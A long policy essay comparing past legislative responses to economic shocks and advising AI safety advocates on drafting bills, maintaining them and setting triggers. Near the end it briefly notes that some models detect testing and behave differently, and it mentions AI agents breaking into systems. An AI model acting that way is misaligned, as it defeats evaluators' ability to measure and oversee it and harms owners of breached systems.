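Congress has twice passed laws on job losses that advocates had drafted years before, one on retraining in 1962 and one on notice of plant closings in 1988. Both times the sponsors gave up much of what they wanted, and the 1988 law passed when unemployment was at its lowest in 14 years. The financial crisis of 2008, the release of ChatGPT and job losses from Chinese imports led to very different results.

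### The automation scare of the 1960s

The US economy was in recession from April 1960 to February 1961. Unemployment rose from 5.0 percent in June 1959 to 7.1 percent in May 1961. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) quotes a February 1961 *Time* article, "The Automation Jobless," according to which nobody had separated the jobs lost to machines from those lost to weak business. Many labor experts blamed automation anyway. On May 25, 1961, in the speech better known for proposing a moon landing, President Kennedy asked Congress for a program to retrain several hundred thousand workers.

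Kennedy could send a bill four days later because others had worked on the idea for years. Pennsylvania had run a retraining program since 1952, according to Kremen's *MDTA*, a history of the resulting Manpower Development and Training Act. In late 1959 an official from that program suggested a national version to Senator Joseph Clark and then drafted the bill. The Labor Department had also written reports on retraining that the Eisenhower administration never acted on. Arthur Goldberg, Kennedy's choice for labor secretary, asked for them before taking office.

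The act became law in less than ten months, on March 15, 1962, but the American Vocational Association, a lobby group for vocational educators, reshaped it first. The Pennsylvania official had drafted Clark's bill at the association's headquarters. When the administration's version put the Labor Department in charge of training, the association proposed 34 amendments, and the Senate subcommittee accepted 20. The bill lost its full federal funding, its payments for workers who moved to find jobs, and most of the Labor Department's control over the courses. Union leaders testified for stronger federal control, but they had treated retraining as a low priority until then. The educators, who had been involved since the first draft, got most of what they wanted.

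The history of a companion law suggests that who is president can matter more than a good draft. Senator Paul Douglas introduced a bill to help depressed areas in July 1955. Congress passed versions of it in 1958 and 1960, but Eisenhower vetoed both. Kennedy campaigned on the vetoes in West Virginia and signed a similar bill in May 1961.

The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) describes a 1964 open letter to President Johnson from 35 intellectuals, activists and technologists. The signers, who were among the people most excited about automation, cited productivity growth of more than 3.5 percent a year for three years. They predicted even faster growth and an economy that could support everyone, whether or not they worked. That August, Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress.

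The commission first met in January 1965. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (February 1966), recommended government jobs for the long-term unemployed, a minimum family income and 14 years of free education. But the commission noted in the introduction that unemployment had fallen from 5.4 percent to about 4 percent since early 1964, and that people were now worrying about inflation. Five of the 14 members complained that the report lacked urgency. In December 1966, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books pointed out that the economy had already been booming when Congress set the commission up.

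The commission also concluded that weak demand had kept unemployment high, and that technology had mostly determined which workers lost their jobs. The alarm of 1961 was therefore largely wrong about the cause of national unemployment. According to The American Interest, automation badly hurt American industry later, after the recession of 1973–74, by which time hardly anyone was debating it and politicians preferred to blame Japan.

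Congress never guaranteed everyone a job or an income, though it paid for many public jobs in the 1970s. The retraining act outlasted the fear that led to it. As unemployment fell, however, its programs shifted from workers displaced by automation to young people, minorities and the poor, according to the Congressional Research Service (1983). Mullin (2022), in *The Many Lives of Federal Job Training*, reports that its 1973 replacement moved further in that direction, just before the recession that displaced many factory workers.

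The automation commission issued its report eighteen months after the law that created it, and the public had lost interest by then. A commission on AI and work, which some legislators proposed in early 2026, might likewise produce excellent recommendations after Congress has turned to other issues.

### Notice of plant closings

In 1973, members of Congress introduced the first federal bill on warning workers before mass layoffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*. Large steel mills closed in Ohio and Pennsylvania in the following years, and unions came to want much more than a warning. Senator Sherrod Brown recalled at a 2008 hearing that the early proposals would have required employers to give up to 180 days' notice and consult workers' representatives and local officials about ways to save the jobs (Senate Committee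 on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, *Plant Closings, Workers' Rights, and the WARN Act's 20th Anniversary*, 2009).

In November 1985 the House defeated a bill requiring 90 days' notice of layoffs by 208 votes to 203. The Los Angeles Times' *Debate Goes On Over Advance Layoff Notice* described phone banks and letter-writing campaigns by businesses across the country. The Texas Observer (1985) reported that the bill had already lost its requirement to consult unions, but that business lobbyists still warned of labor's hidden agenda. Weakening the bill hadn't won enough votes to pass it. The Reagan administration's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1985) opposed any such law and said that the labor secretary was setting up a task force to study the issue.

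Senators Edward Kennedy and Howard Metzenbaum tried again in 1987. They began by proposing 180 days' notice of a closing and ended with 60, and they dropped a requirement for companies to justify a closing with financial data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes 60-Day Notice for Closings*. Democrats then put the 60-day rule into a large trade bill, and Reagan vetoed the bill in May 1988 because of the rule. The Los Angeles Times' *Trade Bill Vetoed; House Overrides* quoted a leading House Democrat who welcomed the veto as a campaign issue.

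Metzenbaum reintroduced the rule as a separate bill, and Senate leaders refused to consider new trade legislation until Congress had dealt with it. The Senate passed the bill 72 to 23 (Voteview, *Vote 645*, 1988), and the House passed it 286 to 136 (Los Angeles Times, *The House*). Both margins were large enough to override a veto. Reagan let the bill become law on August 4 without signing it, which Republicans hoped would weaken the issue before the election (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

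Reagan mentioned in his statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that unemployment was at its lowest in 14 years. It had passed 10 percent in 1982, when steel towns were in deep trouble, but no notice law followed. Plant closings gave the bill its supporters and kept them angry for 15 years, but it passed because an election was three months away and Reagan wanted a trade bill. An organization timing its campaign by unemployment figures would have expected the window about six years too early.

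Advocates had considered restrictions on closing plants and major changes to unemployment insurance, but the compromise kept only disclosure, according to the Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Plant Closings and Layoffs to Reduce Community Disruptions*. The act gave the Labor Department no power to enforce it, so workers had to sue. At the 2008 hearing, Richard Trumka, then the second-ranking official of the AFL-CIO, cited a government audit of layoffs in 2001. The audit found that only about a quarter of mass layoffs and plant closures were subject to the act, and that employers gave notice in about a third of those.

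Supporters who accept a weak law often expect to strengthen it later, but in this case the Congressional Research Service found that Congress had changed only some terminology by 2013. Still, a weak law can be useful in ways its sponsors didn't foresee. In 2025 New York began asking employers whether automation had contributed to a layoff, and it only had to add a question to an existing notice form.

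### Job losses from Chinese imports

China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. American manufacturing employment fell from about 17 million in 2000 to under 12 million in 2010. At the 2008 hearing, Trumka told senators that the country had lost 3.6 million manufacturing jobs since 1998 and that more than 40,000 manufacturing establishments had closed since 2000. But advocates didn't have an accepted estimate of how many of these jobs had been lost because of China and how many because of automation or recessions.

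The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson produced the best-known estimate by comparing areas whose industries competed with Chinese goods to areas where they did not. They attributed about a quarter of the decline in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. Their paper appeared in the *American Economic Review* in October 2013, almost 12 years after China joined the World Trade Organization. In a later paper with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, they estimated the total loss between 1999 and 2011 at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs, including those at suppliers and local businesses. By the time that paper came out in 2016, many of the workers had retired, moved or gone onto disability benefits.

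Legislators already had a program for workers displaced by imports. Trade Adjustment Assistance had offered them retraining and income support since 1962. Congress expanded it in 2002 and 2009, then let it lapse in 2022. Mullin cites a research review that found the program's results poor. In October 2007, while factories were closing, the House passed a bill that would have extended notice of layoffs from 60 to 90 days and given workers other help, but the Senate committee that received it took no action.

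The largest political response was tariffs. In 2018 President Trump taxed steel, aluminum and a wide range of Chinese goods, using powers Congress had given presidents in 1962 and 1974, so he needed no new law. The 1962 act that created assistance for displaced workers also contained the national security power he used for the steel tariffs. A president who wants to act quickly may well choose whatever existing law allows, even if a better bill is waiting in Congress.

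Tariffs did little for the people who had lost their jobs. In a 2024 paper with Anne Beck, the same three economists found that the 2018 and 2019 tariffs had not increased employment in the industries they protected, though people in the places that made the protected goods became more likely to vote Republican. Job losses eventually changed American politics, but much too late to help those workers and in a form few specialists had recommended.

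Of the five cases, this one most resembles the gradual job losses that Leicht expects from AI. The jobs disappeared over many years, from overlapping causes that researchers could separate only afterward. It is also the least encouraging case for a group that plans to wait for good evidence of AI's effect on employment.

### The consumer finance agency

In the summer of 2007, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission in the journal *Democracy*. The new federal regulator would check loans and credit cards the way another agency already checked household goods. Warren pointed out that the government wouldn't let anyone sell a toaster with a one-in-five chance of catching fire, but lenders could sell a mortgage with a one-in-five chance of ending in foreclosure.

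This was an article rather than a bill, but the idea was easy to understand. It appeared more than a year before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. In November 2008, Warren became head of the panel that oversaw the bank bailout for Congress, which gave her an official position to promote the idea. The Treasury included a version of the agency in its reform plan of June 2009, and the House passed its bill that December. The Senate approved the final text by 60 votes to 39, and President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on July 21, 2010, about 22 months after Lehman failed.

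Warren's idea survived better than the earlier drafts on jobs. The new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could write rules for mortgages, credit cards and many other products, and it got its money from the Federal Reserve instead of relying on Congress for funding every year. Its supporters had to place it inside the Federal Reserve, exempt most car dealers and leave the supervision of smaller banks to existing regulators. They also gave up a plan to make lenders offer simple standard loans alongside complicated ones. A council of other regulators could overturn the bureau's rules.

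It helped a great deal that the agency would regulate mortgages, because bad mortgages had done the damage. Democrats also held large majorities in both chambers. Chatham House, a British think tank that compared the response to the financial crisis with responses to other shocks, adds that officials understood how the trouble spread and already had institutions able to act. A frontier safety bill proposed after a wave of layoffs would be much less closely connected to the problem, and the new Senate has 56 Democrats, fewer than Obama had.

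An agency founded in a crisis also has to survive after the public has forgotten the crisis. In February 2025, Trump's acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered its staff to stop most of their work. Republicans had opposed the bureau since before it opened in July 2011, and they still opposed it after more than 13 years of operation.

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within two months it had about 100 million users. The blog The Option Space treats the release as a policy window, since politicians suddenly wanted to know what AI could do and whether it was dangerous. The window opened because of a demonstration of capability rather than economic damage, and most advocates had few proposals ready when it did.

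The European Union was the main exception. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The original text contained almost nothing about general-purpose models. Advocates got binding rules on the most capable models largely because legislators were still negotiating the act when the window opened and could amend it. The act entered into force in August 2024.

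Elsewhere they got less. World leaders and officials signed a non-binding declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. President Biden issued an executive order that October, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Several governments did create AI safety institutes to test models and build expertise.

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) concludes that the window was too small for what advocates tried to do with it. In Leicht's view, rules about abilities that models didn't yet have would burden companies with paperwork at once but wouldn't noticeably improve anyone's life until later. Some advocates had stressed the danger of AI-designed pathogens because politicians could picture it. They lost credibility when evidence suggested that the models of the time gave limited help with designing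 such pathogens.

Leicht also writes that safety groups made enemies. Opponents of SB 1047 kept fighting after its sponsors had made large concessions, and by the end they knew one another and knew which arguments worked. In Europe, safety groups helped rescue the whole AI Act to save the part they cared about, and gained a reputation for wanting to slow everything down. Leicht would have used the window mainly to build and protect the safety institutes, which attracted little opposition and could speak with authority in the next window.

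Events since then support parts of this account. The American institute outlasted Biden's order, although the Trump administration renamed it, dropping "safety". But SB 1047 still had some value. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, returned with the narrower SB 53, which became law a year after the veto. The bill's drafters learned from the defeat which provisions the governor and the industry wouldn't accept, and they could hardly have learned that by holding the bill back.

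Leicht's advice also depends on how AI develops. If dangers grow gradually, with smaller accidents before larger ones, advocates lose little by saving their effort for a later window. Leicht concedes that the argument is less persuasive if AI abilities jump suddenly, without warning. The September 2026 window came with warnings in the form of break-ins by AI agents. Congress had several safety bills to revive by then, but it passed none of them before the election.

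### September 11 and drafts that should have stayed on the shelf

Preparing a proposal in advance also helps people with bad ideas. In January 1998, a group of foreign policy writers and former officials publicly urged President Clinton to remove Saddam Hussein from power in Iraq. Some of them held senior posts under George W. Bush at the time of the September 11 attacks in 2001. Iraq had no part in the attacks, but the shock made a long-standing plan for regime change look like a response to them. The United States invaded in March 2003, and its inspectors later found no stockpiles of the weapons of mass destruction that had been the main justification for the war.

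The State Department had organized a large project with Iraqi exiles on how to run the country after Saddam, but the Pentagon mostly ignored this more careful draft. The episode shows two risks of preparing a proposal and waiting for a crisis. Officials may prefer someone else's draft, and a crisis makes it easy to adopt an idea that suits the mood without asking whether it addresses the problem.

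### How the five cases compare

| | Signal | Drafted beforehand | Window | What passed | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Unemployment of 7.1%, later fast productivity growth | State retraining program, Senate bill, shelved reports | About four years from 1961 | Retraining act, commission | Federal control of training, guaranteed jobs and incomes |
| Plant closings | Mill closures from the 1970s | Bills from 1973 | About ten weeks in 1988 | 60 days' notice | 180 days, consultation, federal enforcement |
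| Chinese imports | Factory losses from about 2000 | Assistance program of 1962, House bill of 2007 | No clear one for workers | Temporary expansions of assistance, then tariffs | Longer notice, timely help |
| Consumer finance | Bank failures and foreclosures | Warren's article of 2007 | About 22 months from September 2008 | A new regulator | Full independence, standard loans, some coverage |
| ChatGPT | A striking new capability | The EU's AI Act, little elsewhere | About two years from November 2022 | EU rules, safety institutes | US federal law, SB 1047 |

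The window dates are judgments. The plant-closing window runs from Reagan's veto to the day the bill became law, but starting with the first steel closures would make it more than ten years long. A historian can easily choose dates that fit a theory.

None of the three episodes about jobs produced its main law when job losses were worst. The retraining act came fairly close, ten months after unemployment peaked in May 1961. The notice law came six years after its most obvious opportunity, and the tariffs came after manufacturing employment had been growing again for several years. Political conditions fit the dates better, since Kennedy's election, the 1988 campaign and Trump's first victory each came shortly before the government acted.

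### Successful drafts are easier to remember

Almost every successful law in these cases began as an earlier draft, but that doesn't show that preparation works. Historians usually start with a law and trace its origins, so they rarely study the drafts that were abandoned.

Suppose advocates prepare 100 proposals, a window opens for 20 of them, and 10 become law. An organization deciding how to spend its money needs to know that 90% of the proposals failed. Someone who studied only the 10 laws would miss those failures and might conclude that preparation leads to success, since every law began as a prepared draft.

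Judging whether preparation helps also requires a comparison with proposals that were not prepared in advance. If 10 percent of prepared proposals and 2 percent of unprepared ones become law, preparing them is worthwhile even though most fail. If the two rates are the same, preparation achieves nothing. None of the five cases provides either rate.

In each recent two-year Congress, members have introduced more than 15,000 bills and resolutions, and only a few hundred have become law. Many of the failures were never serious attempts, so these figures overstate the odds against a careful draft with good sponsors. With so many bills introduced, members have proposed almost everything at some point, so one can find an earlier bill behind nearly any law.

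The five cases include many failed drafts, such as the commission's minimum income, the 1985 notice bill and the House bill of 2007. People remember these mainly because a related law passed or a famous crisis was underway. A well-made proposal for a crisis that never came would leave little trace outside a think tank's archive.

### How often do shocks change the law?

One way around this problem is to compare shocks that led to action with those that didn't, as The Option Space does for international agreements. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, and within five months governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping countries after an accident. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to major changes in American nuclear regulation but no treaty. The 2011 Fukushima accident had the same top severity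 rating as Chernobyl but produced only a nonbinding action plan.

The blog attributes the speed of the response after Chernobyl partly to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already had nuclear experts, people who could draft a treaty and the Soviet Union as a member. Fallout had also crossed borders, and its source was clear. These explanations are plausible, but the blog covers selected well-known cases, not every accident. The agency also existed in 1979 and 2011, so its presence alone can't have been enough.

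Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin studied many more events in a 2020 paper on mass shootings and state gun laws in the United States over about 25 years. In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in the affected state introduced about 15 percent more gun bills. The number of new laws loosening gun restrictions rose by 75 percent where Republicans controlled the legislature, but the researchers found no significant effect on the laws enacted where Democrats did.

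These results give advocates strong reason to doubt that a shock will help their own side. Shootings reliably led to new bills, but which laws passed depended on who was in power, and many states did the opposite of what gun control groups wanted. After a wave of AI layoffs, one legislature might restrict AI companies while another subsidizes them to attract jobs.

In a 2021 study of natural disasters, Daniel Nohrstedt and colleagues looked for a similar effect across 85 countries over eight years. Countries with more frequent or more severe disasters didn't improve their policies for reducing disaster risk any more than other countries did, after controlling for national income, the type of hazard and the initial quality of the policies. Countries with similar disasters made quite different amounts of progress, so something other than the damage must explain the difference.

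Preparation could be part of the explanation, but neither study recorded whether anyone had a draft ready. Both concern sudden events, and an economic indicator that worsens slowly might have even less effect. To measure the effect of preparation, researchers could list every proposal that a set of organizations had ready in a given year, before anyone knew which crises were coming. They could then follow all of them for a decade, alongside similar ideas that nobody had drafted.

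## What should be prepared, and what should trigger its use?

A group that prepares for a policy window has to budget for keeping its staff until the window opens, as well as for drafting bills. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small group that lobbied Congress for strict AI safety rules, had published a model bill by April 2024 and met with congressional offices more than 400 times by spring 2025. In June 2025 it ran out of money and laid off most of its staff. Fifteen months later, in September 2026, members of Congress were looking for safety bills to revive. CAIP says it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months to restart. At that rate, keeping the team together for those fifteen months would have cost about $2.25 million.

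### The parts of a prepared proposal

An advocate needs bill text in two lengths. The short version, two or three pages long, specifies who has a duty, what the duty is, who enforces it and what happens to a company that breaks it. According to gabsherm, the 2008 bank rescue grew largely out of a three-page proposal the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis. Congress added substantial oversight, and the final law was well over a hundred pages long, but the Treasury's draft had set the terms of the negotiation.

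The full version contains the definitions, powers, appeals and start dates that lawyers will argue over. It takes much longer to write than a statement of principles. Hawley and Blumenthal published a one-page framework for AI rules in September 2023 but did not introduce their bill on evaluating AI systems until two years later. CAIP's model bill would have required private audits of the most advanced models. A small government office would have checked the audits and could have blocked a release. The bill also covered liability, reports on large sales of AI chips, and emergency powers.

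In a March 2026 report on governing AI after a crisis, Chatham House recommends fixing the core of an agreement in advance and making the rest modular, so that negotiators can choose the parts that suit the crisis. It also recommends relying on existing enforcement bodies. Its example is a US-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, which was ready years before governments agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The report is mainly about treaties, but a bill can also have modules. A safety group could lead with incident reporting after a cyberattack and with disclosure of new capabilities after a wave of layoffs, while keeping the same regulator and penalties.

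Sponsors will also want to know what the bill would cost and whether it would survive in court. CAIP estimated that its rules would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion, which is less than 1 percent of the industry's 2025 revenue. A group's estimate of its own bill won't convince opponents, so an outside economist should check it in advance. A legal analysis should cover which agency would enforce the rules, whether the bill overrides state laws, and how companies might challenge it.

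Congressional staff often asked CAIP what other groups thought of its policies. A prepared proposal should therefore come with a list of likely sponsors, preferably from both parties and the right committees, and a list of organizations that have agreed to endorse it. Senator Mark Kelly had endorsements ready when he introduced the AI Horizon Fund bill in September 2026. His office's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) includes statements from a former commerce secretary, the president of the Teamsters union and a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Without this preparation, even a modest bill can appear to have little support. CAIP was the only listed endorser of a 2024 bill that would have spent $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers.

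Relationships with staff take the most time to build. CAIP had two lobbyists to cover all 535 members of Congress, and it tried to spend half an hour about once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. None of those bills passed, but the offices' acceptance of the edits suggests that staff took CAIP seriously.

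Even good relationships may not get an outside group's text into law. In all three of gabsherm's examples of prepared ideas that became law after a shock, the proposals came through relationships inside government. One was a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which drew heavily on recommendations a federal commission had published nine months before the public learned of the SolarWinds hack. A safety group might therefore do better to get its ideas into a commission's report or an agency's plan than to publish another bill under its own name.

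### Tasks for the first days

People who work on AI policy sometimes talk about preparing for a "February 2020" moment, meaning the weeks before COVID-19 took over American politics. They advise groups to choose the one to three crises that seem most likely and write a checklist for each, with specific tasks that staff can start immediately. Each group then works backward from its checklists to find what it is missing. If the first task is to call a committee's chief counsel, for example, someone has to meet that person beforehand.

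A checklist for a wave of layoffs might look like this:

| When | Task | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Compare the figures with the trigger and ask two outside economists about the cause | Policy analyst |
| Day 1 | Call the likely sponsors' staff and ask what they need | Lobbyist |
| Day 2 | Update the short text and one-page summary, then send them | Author of the bill |
| Day 3 | Confirm endorsements and collect statements | Coalition organizer |
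| Days 4–7 | Give the sponsor the full text and cost estimate, and brief reporters | Lobbyist and press officer |
| Day 14 | Decide whether to continue or stand down | Director |

Each task needs a named person and a substitute, because the lobbyist may be on vacation when the news breaks. Chatham House recommends practicing with tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. A two-hour exercise could reveal that a sponsor's aide has changed jobs or that nobody has authority to approve a press release.

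The decision on day 14 limits the harm from a false alarm, but fear of raising one can make people wait too long. Agreeing on a trigger in advance helps with both problems, since staff don't have to argue during an emergency about what counts as one.

### What goes stale

Bills that have not passed expire when a new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. The safety bills of December 2026 will need new numbers and, in some cases, new sponsors. Committee leaders will change with the Senate majority, and some of the staff who know the bills will leave.

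CAIP rewrote its model bill in April 2025 to appeal to Republicans, relying more on private auditors and less on a government agency. Democrats will control both chambers in 2027, but Trump will still be able to veto bills, so neither the 2024 version nor the 2025 one fits this situation well. Technical definitions become outdated even faster. CAIP's bill covered models based partly on the amount of computation used to train them, and a more efficient training method could make that number useless. The bill would have set up an office to update such thresholds.

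Wyden's unemployment insurance proposal shows how long a draft can last if it is maintained. The Senate Finance Committee (2021) released an early version in April 2021, when a supporter described it as a step toward a just recovery from the pandemic. *Wyden, Bennet, Beyer Introduce Bicameral Bill to Overhaul Unemployment Insurance* (Senate Finance Committee, 2023) presented the next version as preparation for a recession. The *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) followed with six co-sponsors.

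By October 2026, Wyden was addressing the problem of AI. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) says that the new bill builds on the earlier one, and links to draft text, a summary, an explanation of each section and statements of support. In a white paper that summer, Wyden had also outlined a tax on data centers to pay for help to workers. Few safety groups have a package this complete.

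However, none of the versions had become law in five and a half years. Wyden's staff also had to keep changing details. The 2025 bill would have given states until January 1, 2027, to meet its new standards for regular benefits, while the 2026 US Senate text would give them until January 1, 2028. A safety group could revise its own draft every six months and after each national election, and should make one person responsible for the revisions.

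### Four conditions for a trigger

A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that starts a planned action when met. For a campaign based on layoffs, a sensible trigger has four parts: how large the change is, how long it lasts, whether it is attributed to AI, and whether there is a willing sponsor. The rules below are illustrative, and the last column applies them to the evidence available in early December 2026.

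| Condition | Illustrative rule | Met in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The employment gap between young workers in AI-exposed jobs and their peers widens by 5 points in a year | Not quite. It widened by about 4 points in 11 months |
| Persistence | The change appears in two successive updates, at least three months apart | Probably, since the gap was wider in 2026 than in 2025 |
| Attribution | Two independent studies comparing exposed and less exposed workers agree, and no equally good study contradicts them | Partly. American and French studies found an effect, but a Canadian one found no broad evidence of it |
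| Willing sponsor | A member of a relevant committee agrees to introduce the bill within two weeks | Yes for several safety bills, but for reasons other than layoffs |

The size should refer to a measure of the expected harm. Employment among young people in exposed jobs reflects some of what unemployment and layoff figures miss, but it excludes older workers.

Requiring high numbers to persist protects a group from being misled by a single month. In November 2026, employers blamed AI for almost 17 times as many job cuts as in October. A rule based only on size would have triggered a campaign, while one that also required a second high month would have delayed the decision until the December count came out in early January. A month's delay uses up a large part of a short policy window.

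Political pressure depends on whether the public blames AI for layoffs, which a poll can measure, but an advocate can honestly cite the layoffs only if the evidence supports that belief. Chatham House recommends that governments investigate crises together and publish a joint finding, and notes that disputes about the origin of COVID-19 fueled division. A safety group could similarly ask several economists, including skeptics, to agree beforehand on what data would persuade them that AI was to blame.

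Requiring all four conditions makes false alarms rare but real shocks easy to miss. Suppose each condition has an 80 percent chance of being met after a real AI shock and a 50 percent chance in an ordinary downturn. If the conditions are independent, all four would be met in only 41 percent of real shocks (0.8⁴) and 6 percent of ordinary downturns (0.5⁴). In practice, the conditions would tend to occur together, which would raise both figures.

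A two-stage plan reduces this trade-off. When any two of the four conditions hold, staff could update the draft and call likely sponsors, which wastes little effort if the alarm is false. They would begin a public campaign about layoffs only when all four hold.

A willing sponsor should not have to wait for the other conditions to be met. If a capable senator offers to introduce a safety bill, a group should accept even if there have been no layoffs. The three economic conditions should decide only whether the group uses layoffs as an argument. Incidents such as the break-ins of 2026 need a separate trigger, because they would have failed every economic test.

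### Does backlash need a two-point rise in unemployment?

Hall's threshold for a backlash is a two-point rise in unemployment that the public blames on AI. This is a trigger of this kind, though Hall uses it to forecast public anger, not to decide when a group should act. In Free Systems, Hall justifies the number by arguing that a rise of that size would have reversed Trump's 2024 victory, at about one point of the vote for each point of unemployment.

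The same reasoning could justify a lower number. Trump won Pennsylvania, which gave him his Electoral College majority, by about 1.7 percentage points. He would have lost the state if slightly under one percent of its voters had switched from him to Kamala Harris. But a two-point rise in unemployment would not have changed the result in 1984, when Ronald Reagan won by 18 points. A threshold derived this way depends on how close the last election was.

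Hall also warns that the link between the economy and votes has weakened as politics has become more polarized. An AI boom could differ from past downturns by combining rising unemployment with fast growth. Voters might then react less because the economy looked healthy, or more because others were getting rich. Hall uses "backlash" to mean something more than lost votes, including demands for punitive policies. Voters who replace a president over unemployment may have no opinion on how to regulate AI.

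History gives a rough test of whether such demands follow a two-point rise:

| Period | Rise in US unemployment | What many people blamed | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–1961 | 5.0% to 7.1% | Automation | Retraining |
| 2000–2003 | 3.9% to 6.3% | A recession, and in factory towns Chinese imports | Help for displaced workers, with broad tariffs on China only in 2018 |
| 2007–2009 | 4.4% to 10.0% | Banks and mortgage lenders | Strict financial rules |
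| 2026 | No comparable rise | AI, before any large loss of jobs | Bills to tax or part-nationalize AI companies, local opposition to data centers |

The first case met Hall's threshold almost exactly, but Congress did not punish the companies that automated. In the last case, politicians proposed punitive measures even though unemployment had not reached the threshold. Hall wrote in May 2026 that politicians were not yet pushing a radical agenda on AI. Sanders introduced his stock tax a month later and his bill to ban superintelligence in September.

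Hall could fairly answer that a bill with no co-sponsors is not a backlash, and that a two-point rise in unemployment would turn such proposals into a mass movement. The financial crisis fits that prediction best, because unemployment rose sharply and the public knew whom to blame. Four cases can't establish a threshold, but they suggest that blame matters at least as much as the size of the rise. A safety group would learn more from a monthly poll on what people think is causing job losses than from waiting for unemployment to rise two points.

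A two-point rise would also come very late as a signal to begin work. It might be useful as a deadline, since a group whose proposal isn't ready by then has certainly waited too long.

### Writing the trigger into law

Congress could also pass a law now that takes effect only when a measured change occurs. Wyden's bill would do this for unemployment benefits. Blake reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5 percent, compared with the current standard of up to 26. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) also reports the 52-week figure.

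The 2025 version shows how such a trigger works in detail. According to the Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025), benefits would have lengthened in steps as unemployment rose:

| Unemployment rate | Extended benefits |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 13 weeks |
| 6.5% | 26 weeks |
| 7.5% | 39 weeks |
| 8.5% | 52 weeks |

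These weeks were in addition to at least 26 weeks of regular benefits, so someone could have received 78 weeks in total. If the 2026 bill kept that arrangement, the news reports understate its maximum.

The first step used a three-month average, so one bad month could not set it off. The bill also had a faster trigger for a sudden downturn, which would have made 13 extra weeks available if the national average rose at least half a point above its lowest level of the preceding 12 months, even if unemployment was still low. That rule closely resembles one the economist Claudia Sahm designed to detect recessions early. In the summer of 2024, Sahm's rule signaled a recession that didn't come. A false alarm in this program would do little damage, because the government would only pay somewhat more to people who were out of work.

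The highest step would rarely apply. Since 1948, national unemployment has reached 8.5 percent in only four periods: the mid-1970s, the early 1980s, the years after the 2008 financial crisis, and 2020. The economists Hall cites expect 6 percent unemployment in 2030 even if AI advances rapidly, enough to reach only the lowest step.

None of these conditions requires proof that AI caused the unemployment, because people without jobs need income whatever the cause. Wyden's separate retraining program is harder to run, because officials would have to decide whether a particular person lost their job because of technology.

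A legislated trigger has a clear advantage over waiting for a window, because the measure can start in a crisis without Congress acting again, even if legislators are in recess or fighting about something else. It may also be easier to accept, because a senator who thinks mass unemployment is unlikely can expect the law to cost little. Hall favors "self-activating triggers" partly for this reason. AI companies could promise to share profits and compensate workers only if measured unemployment reached a certain level, so a mistaken forecast wouldn't lead to drastic measures.

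A trigger makes an unpopular measure somewhat easier to pass, but Congress still needs a majority to pass it now. Blake thought Wyden's bill was unlikely to get through the Finance Committee, which Republicans controlled. Democrats will control the committee in 2027, but the bill would still need Republican votes in the full Senate.

A later Congress can also override or repeal a trigger. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that cut Medicare payments to doctors if spending grew too fast. After one cut took effect in 2002, doctors objected, and Congress repeatedly overrode the formula before repealing it in 2015. A trigger that lengthens unemployment benefits would probably be safer, since few legislators want to take money from people who have just lost their jobs. But legislators would face pressure to undo a trigger that restricted AI companies, because it would bind well-funded companies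 just when their products were most valuable.

### Could a safety duty work this way?

It would be strange for Congress to make AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities only once unemployment passes 8.5 percent. A dangerous model might appear while unemployment is low, and a recession caused by a bank failure would trigger the testing requirements for no good reason.

A safety duty needs a trigger that measures danger. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and it gives developers of such models extra duties. Calculations are easy to count but only loosely related to what a model can do. Congress could instead base the trigger on a test result, such as how much a model helps a novice plan an attack, or on the share of a company's AI research that its models do without human help.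 It could also use an incident, such as a model reaching an outside system without permission.

Chatham House similarly recommends that governments have emergency powers that start automatically under conditions defined beforehand. Officials could then demand data quickly, restrict an AI system temporarily and contact other governments. Courts and legislators would oversee the use of these powers to prevent abuse. The conditions would have to be exact, because a government that wanted more power could interpret "a serious AI incident" to mean almost anything.

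The danger of an AI model is harder to measure than unemployment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has no stake in whether unemployment benefits last longer, but an AI company has a strong interest in staying below a threshold that would delay its product. The company might test less, test badly or stop training just short of the limit. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently afterward. Unless an independent evaluator has access to unreleased models, the trigger might never operate.

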